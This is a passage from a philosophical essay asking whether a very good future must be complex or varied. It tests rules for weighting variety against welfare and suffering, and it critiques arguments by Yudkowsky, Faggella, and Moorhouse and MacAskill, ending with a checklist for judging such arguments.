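$$V(W) = v_1 + \cdots + v_n + c(W)$$

where $c(W)$ depends on how the parts fit together. Every life in a world of copies then counts in full, but a world of different lives may be better because its $c$ is higher.

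The principle does not imply that $c$ rises with variety. In a string quartet, four different parts sound better than four players in unison, but four different quartets played at once have even more variety and sound terrible. When a whole city stands still for two minutes to remember its dead, the sameness is the point, and one man chatting on his phone adds variety but spoils the tribute. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about lives when he imagines aliens who get bored so easily that they never play a game long enough to become good at it.

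Moore applied the principle to bad things as well. He counted the enjoyment of cruelty among the great evils, so for him pleasure can be part of a whole that is much worse than its parts would suggest. For Nozick, degree of unity always counts in a thing's favour, but Moore leaves people to judge each whole for themselves. His principle therefore lets someone say that variety improves a community of good lives without saying the same about a prison with many kinds of torment. Her only evidence that variety does improve the community, though, is her judgement about cases, and the utilitarian will suspect that she is judging as a visitor.

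### Whether a very good future has to be varied

One version of the necessity claim is easy to accept. If a good life needs things like love and learning, then describing even one such life takes a great many bits, and a future without any can't be very good. People who think tiny moments of pleasure can add up to a very good future will reject even this. Yudkowsky's view of boredom supports this version and adds that a long life has to keep changing. But his view doesn't require any variety *between* lives, so a trillion copies of one endlessly inventive life would satisfy it. A trillion people who each lived for a single perfect afternoon would also satisfy it, since none of them would live long enough to get bored.

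Whether a very good future needs many kinds of life depends on how quickly copies lose value. Suppose that all the copies of any one life, however many there are, are together worth at most $B$. A future with $k$ kinds of life is then worth at most $kB$, so a future worth $v$ must have

$$k \geq \frac{v}{B}$$

If each copy is worth half the one before and no single life is worth more than 1, then all the copies of one life are together worth at most $B = 2$, and a future worth a million needs at least half a million kinds of life. This rule therefore establishes a version of the necessity claim, for anyone who can accept what it implies about suffering and large universes. If copies count in full, or by the square root of their number, there is no such limit, and enough copies of one good life will reach any value. The $1/n$ rule also sets no limit, but reaching a million with copies of a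 life worth 1 would take about $10^{434{,}294}$ of them, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

Even the halving rule requires only that many kinds of life exist, not that they are equally common. A future could have a million different good lives and $10^{24}$ extra copies of one of them. It would still be worth at least a million, but its effective number of kinds of life would be barely above 1. Its Kolmogorov complexity could be modest too, because a program could search all possible lives up to a given length and keep the good ones. If value is complex, the program's test for a good life will be long, but it could still be much shorter than a full description of one real village.

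Moore's principle could support the claim only if sameness reduced value enormously. Suppose a trillion people have identical lives, each worth 1, and a future counts as "very good" once its value reaches a million. To keep this future below that level, the penalty $c$ would have to cancel more than 99.9999 percent of the lives' value, and it would have to grow with almost every happy person added. Someone who believes this has to say that a woman's wonderful life adds almost nothing because people she will never meet have lives identical to hers.

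A small positive $c$ is much more plausible. A varied future would then be better than a uniform one with equally good lives, and the best possible future would probably be varied, though the uniform future could still be very good.

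## Rebuilding the argument with the missing premises

If variety improves a future whose inhabitants already have good lives, someone can still make a case for a complex future. She has to compare it with a particular simple rival, such as a galaxy of orgasmium, and supply the premises that the usual argument leaves out:

1. The complex future contains welfare subjects.
2. Their lives are good on balance.
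3. Those lives contain certain goods, which she names: friendship, for example, or knowledge, music and freedom.
4. Variety among those goods adds value, by a rule that she states.
5. The simple rival lacks some of those goods, and whatever it has more of does not make up for the lack.

She can then conclude that the complex future is good, and better than the rival. The second half of line 5 is easy to forget. Orgasmium has no friendship, but it may contain far more pleasure than any society of friends, so we can't tell which is better from the lack of friendship alone.

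The only kind of complexity in these premises is variety among goods. Intricate engines or tax codes don't make a civilization better unless they benefit someone.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. This argument is valid if we assume that a future is good whenever the lives in it are good on balance. Whether it is sound depends on the future in question, and each of the five premises would be denied by someone.

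### What supports the premises, and who would deny them

Hardly anyone will deny that a future of people much like those alive today contains welfare subjects, but the claim is more disputed if most of the inhabitants are digital. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, though more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. In a reply, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, the writer recalls thinking the view important but poorly motivated before reading Seth's article. An arguer can avoid this dispute by describing a future of living people, but she then has to give up the enormous populations that digital minds would make possible.

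Scott Alexander would at least want her to raise the question. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he lists what he hopes Google co-founder Larry Page and the effective accelerationists are thinking about, and puts consciousness first.

The simple rival, the paperclip universe, may have welfare subjects too. One comment in the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* gives an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, and gives a paperclip maximiser that people had built by mistake a medium chance. So the presence of conscious beings in the complex future may not distinguish it from the paperclip universe.

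The claim that lives are good on balance needs evidence about how those lives go, including the worst ones. Another commenter mentioned the Kzinti, warlike aliens from science fiction. Their ideal world has exploration and technology, but also hierarchies, duels to the death and females with barely any minds. Knowing that this world has exploration isn't enough to judge whether life there is good for those who lose the duels.

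The balance also depends on how much weight suffering gets. Suppose a civilization contains happiness worth 1,000 and suffering worth 200, both measured by intensity and duration. With equal weights, the balance is 800. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) reports a personal estimate from draft work that bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. The balance falls to 200 at four times the weight and to −1,000 at ten times.

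On some theories of population, even the step from good lives to a good future fails. On critical-level views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. If that level is 5, a million lives worth 3 each make the world worse by 2 million, although all of those people are glad to be alive.

"On balance" can mean different things if there is a limit to how good a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether to subtract bads from goods before applying the limit, or to apply a limit to each separately. If we subtract first, a million galaxies of happiness cancel out a million galaxies of misery. One more happy solar system can then make the whole future "mostly great", which means at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange. But if we apply the limits separately,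 a single star system's worth of misery can stop a civilization that fills the reachable universe from being mostly great, because its happiness is already near the limit and more of it can't compensate.

Naming the goods in a life requires a view of what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Objective-list theorists add things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and preference-satisfactionists count getting what one wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these theories give similar advice today, because money, education and health make people better off according to all of them. Their advice could conflict in a civilization able to design its own members. It might create beings who are blissful but know nothing and have no friends, or beings who get everything they want but enjoy hardly any of it. A hedonist could still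 accept the premise by listing different pleasures, but would leave knowledge off the list.

MacAskill gives a different reason for caution. He thinks people should act on the assumption that they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. The repaired argument can allow for that, because it needs only enough goods to make one future good, not a complete list of everything that could be good. If the arguer's descendants discover better things, they can add them.

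A classical utilitarian would deny that variety adds anything beyond its effect on happiness, and might also deny that the simple rival comes out worse. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could in several ways benefit more than humans from each unit of resources. They don't recommend orgasmium, but its defenders can use the same point. If simple minds can turn the same matter and energy into much more welfare, the complex future's extra goods have to be worth a great deal.

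### Three rules for adding variety to welfare

How much those goods are worth depends partly on the rule for variety. The table applies three rules to five worlds. $W$ is total welfare, with suffering counted as negative. $D$ is the effective number of kinds, and $G$ is the number of those kinds that are good for somebody. In the empty world, where nobody is conscious, the kinds are kinds of machine. The mixed world has joys worth 900 and suffering worth −1,200, and 50 of its 100 kinds are good. The numbers are made up to illustrate the rules.

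| World | $W$ | $D$ | $G$ | $W + 10D$ | $W(1 + 0.1 \ln D)$ | $W + 10G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform joy** | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| **Varied joy** | 800 | 100 | 100 | 1,800 | 1,168 | 1,800 |
| **Empty complex world** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Varied suffering** | −800 | 100 | 0 | 200 | −1,168 | −800 |
| **Mixed world** | −300 | 100 | 50 | 700 | −438 | 200 |

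All three rules put varied joy above uniform joy, even though it contains less welfare. They differ on the other worlds.

Adding 10 points for every kind gives varied suffering a score of 200. This rule implies that a world where everyone suffers is better than an empty one, provided they suffer in enough different ways. It also places the empty world only 10 points below a world full of joy.

Multiplying welfare by a factor for variety avoids both results. The empty world scores zero because it has no welfare to multiply, and suffering stays negative. But the factor magnifies bad things as well as good ones. At a welfare of −800, uniform suffering would score −800 and varied suffering −1,168, so someone who couldn't relieve the suffering would have a reason to make it more monotonous.

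The mixed world makes this rule look even odder. Suppose its happier inhabitants invent new kinds of music, raising the effective number of kinds from 100 to 150 without changing total welfare. The world's score then falls from −438 to about −450. People who adopt the rule must regret the new music because other people are suffering.

Adding 10 points only for each *good* kind avoids that. It adds nothing to the empty world's score, leaves the world of suffering at −800 whether or not the torments differ, and adds points for new music. But the mixed world then scores 200, because the points for its 50 kinds of joy outweigh its net misery.

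In a more extreme case, 81 inhabitants of the world of varied suffering each get one small pleasure of a different kind, such as a sip of tea or a whiff of rosemary. The bonus is 810 points, which lifts the world above zero.

Cutting the bonus to 5 points gives the mixed world a negative score, −50, and varied joy still beats uniform joy by 1,300 to 1,005. But a world with the same welfare as the mixed world and 100 good kinds would score 200. As long as each new kind earns a fixed bonus, however little of that kind exists, enough kinds will outweigh any given amount of suffering.

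The fixed bonus also matters less as futures grow, like the values that do not scale in Wei Dai's argument. Someone who chose it because it favoured variety on one planet could therefore find that it favours uniformity across a galaxy. If the two joyful worlds had ten times as much welfare but no new kinds, uniform joy would score 10,010 and varied joy 9,000 with the fixed bonus. Under the multiplying rule, varied joy would still score higher, by 11,684 to 10,000.

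A more promising rule multiplies the joys alone. If $J$ is the total of the joys and $S$ the total of the suffering, a world is worth

$$J(1 + 0.1 \ln G) - S$$

or just $-S$ if there are no joys. The sips of tea now add almost nothing, because they contain so little joy. New music is always welcome, and varied torment is no better or worse than uniform torment. Even a trillion kinds of joy would less than quadruple the worth of the joys.

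The mixed world still scores slightly above zero, at about 52. It would fall below zero if the 0.1 in the formula were less than about 0.085, but we can't determine the right number mathematically. Anyone who thinks variety has real value must think it can outweigh something, and in this world it has to outweigh the suffering of people who may get none of the joy.

This question doesn't come up in the repaired argument, because the mixed world already fails the premise that lives are good on balance. That premise is a sensible condition for using the argument, but a poor formula for the value of every possible world. If variety earned no credit until total welfare was positive, a tiny change in welfare could make an enormous difference to a world's value. With 10 points per good kind, a world with 50 good kinds would jump from −1 to 501 when its welfare rose from −1 to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill's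 objection to the million galaxies applies here too.

The choice of rule also affects how much welfare uniform joy needs to overtake varied joy. With 10 points per good kind, it needs more than 1,790, or about 2.2 times the varied world's 800. Under the multiplying rules, it needs only about 1.46 times the varied world's welfare. If orgasmium yields a hundred times more welfare from the same resources, the varied world ranks lower under all of these rules. An objective-list theorist would have to answer that pleasure without knowledge or friendship adds much less to welfare than the hedonist supposes.

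### Three arguments about good futures

*Value is Fragile* supplies most of the premises. Near the end, Yudkowsky says he expects readers to prefer a universe of sentient beings with enjoyable, non-repetitive experiences to a universe of paperclips. He also wants the experiences to be tied to something beyond the beings' own pleasant feelings, and the beings to learn, discover and choose freely. So he names who benefits, says that they enjoy it and gives several of the goods. The paperclip universe clearly lacks these goods, so a future that has them is easily better.

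His list doesn't establish that lives are good on balance, because beings with enjoyable experiences can also have dreadful ones. It also contains no rule for variety. He objects to a mind repeating one experience, but the list leaves open whether a million people with the same rich life would be worse than a million with different ones.

Yudkowsky doesn't think complexity is enough for a good future. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose life stories he could never understand, but he denies that strangeness makes a future good. He compares people who would let go of human values altogether to a designer who wants a better mousetrap but gives up all design rules and collects wood shavings, with any pattern of shavings now as good as any other.

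Some of his wording still makes the mistake easy to make, since he calls the bad futures "dull". *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile* reprints a summary from the LessWrong wiki that begins with "An interesting universe". Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that being interesting makes a future good.

Most of the essay defends the separate claim that these goods will not appear unless the minds that shape the future inherit human values in detail. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that the path to human values seems fortunate to people because they judge it by those same values. Even if Yudkowsky is right about which goods matter, Hanson could be right that they can appear without future minds inheriting human values in detail.

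The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is much more willing to let other minds take over. He thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", according to a June 2025 Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. This would be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants this successor to be conscious and capable of open-ended growth. According to the description of his podcast, The Trajectory, AI and the merging of people with machines will "radically expand the process of life".

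Faggella requires consciousness as well as growth, which rules out a successor that isn't conscious. If he required only growth, he would be making much the same mistake as people who treat complexity as sufficient, because Bostrom's uninhabited society could keep growing too. He also discussed whether an AI's sentience matters, and which kinds of succession to avoid, in an interview with Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter (2026).

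But a conscious, growing mind could be miserable. It might pursue one discovery after another out of unbearable anxiety, and its growth would add new kinds of distress. Neither of Faggella's two criteria excludes this. His definition may, because few people would gladly hand the future to a mind in torment, but only by using the word "gladly" in place of the missing premise about welfare. The interview in The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* episode is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", and anyone who accepts that advice as it stands needs the same premise.

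The criteria also apply only to the successor, not to everyone who lives under it. A single conscious successor could rule a galaxy of unconscious machines, or billions of smaller minds whose lives it ignored. To judge that future, we would have to know about all of them.

Faggella's comparison is harder to win than Yudkowsky's, because the future he has to beat isn't simple. A successor that replaces humanity has to be better than a future in which people go on living, and people already have friendship, music and curiosity. They may also get the benefits of advanced AI without being replaced. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said at a symposium on the worthy successor that there was an option where AI is "just a tool for us". A defender of replacement has to show what that option lacks and that the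 successor's gains would make up for what people lose.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among diverse groups and cultures, science continues to advance, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. This description supplies welfare subjects, good lives and a list of goods, but Moorhouse and MacAskill still think such a future might achieve only a small fraction of the value that is possible.

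Their reasons include the possibility that nearly everyone lives the same life. If diversity matters morally, they say, such a future could lose almost all of its potential value, even if each life were as good as possible. They leave open whether diversity does matter. They also leave open the value of "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A future full of them loses nearly everything worth having on an objective-list theory, but on a hedonist theory a future of friendship and achievement could be the terrible waste, because the same resources could have supported happiness machines.

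Moorhouse and MacAskill come closest to stating a rule for variety when they suggest multiplying happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. A future of happy, free clones might score 0.9 on happiness, 0.9 on autonomy and 0.05 on diversity, for a product of about 0.04. A future of diverse, happy drones with hardly any freedom might score 0.05 on autonomy and 0.9 on the other two, for the same product. A future that scored 0.5 on all three would have a higher product, 0.125.

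This model supports a version of the necessity claim. If $h$, $a$ and $d$ are the scores for happiness, autonomy and diversity, then

$$V = h \times a \times d \leq d$$

because neither of the other factors can exceed 1. A future worth at least half the maximum must therefore have a diversity score of at least 0.5. The sufficiency claim gets no support, since a future with perfect diversity and no happiness is worth nothing.

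The model can't represent suffering because its lowest value is zero, so a world of varied torment would score the same as an empty one. Letting happiness go below zero would make varied torment worse than uniform torment, as in the multiplying rule above. Letting two factors go below zero would create a bigger problem, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss bads separately, and MacAskill says the series focuses mostly on improving good futures rather than preventing ones that are bad overall. Anyone who uses the model should first check that the future is not bad overall.

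A low score in *No Easy Eutopia* also doesn't mean that a future is bad. The essay counts a best possible future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and extinction is better than getting the other for certain. A future can therefore be wonderful and still score far below 0.5. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Today's world might achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value even with all its harm and pain removed. So citing *No Easy Eutopia* can't show that a uniform future would be bad.

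MacAskill also treats diversity as a means. He hopes humanity will reach *viatopia*, his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In such a state, many moral views could probably flourish and many possible futures would remain open. Even someone who thinks diversity has no final value has a good reason to want it, because people who may be wrong about the best future can learn from those who disagree. This reason would weaken if they ever found out which future was best.

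### A checklist for arguments from complexity

1. Who in this future can have a good or bad life, and what is the evidence that they are there?
2. How do their lives go, including the worst ones, and how much weight does suffering get?
3. Which goods do those lives contain? "Richness" and "growth" are too vague to count as answers.
4. Is variety supposed to be good for its own sake, or useful for something else?
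5. If it is good for its own sake, what is the rule, and how does that rule rank varied suffering and a world with more misery than joy?
6. What is the rival, what does it lack, and what does it have more of? An argument that beats paperclips may not beat a future of ordinary people.
7. If every good experience in the future became an equally bad one, would any premise become false? If not, the argument supports the terrible future as well as it supports the good one.
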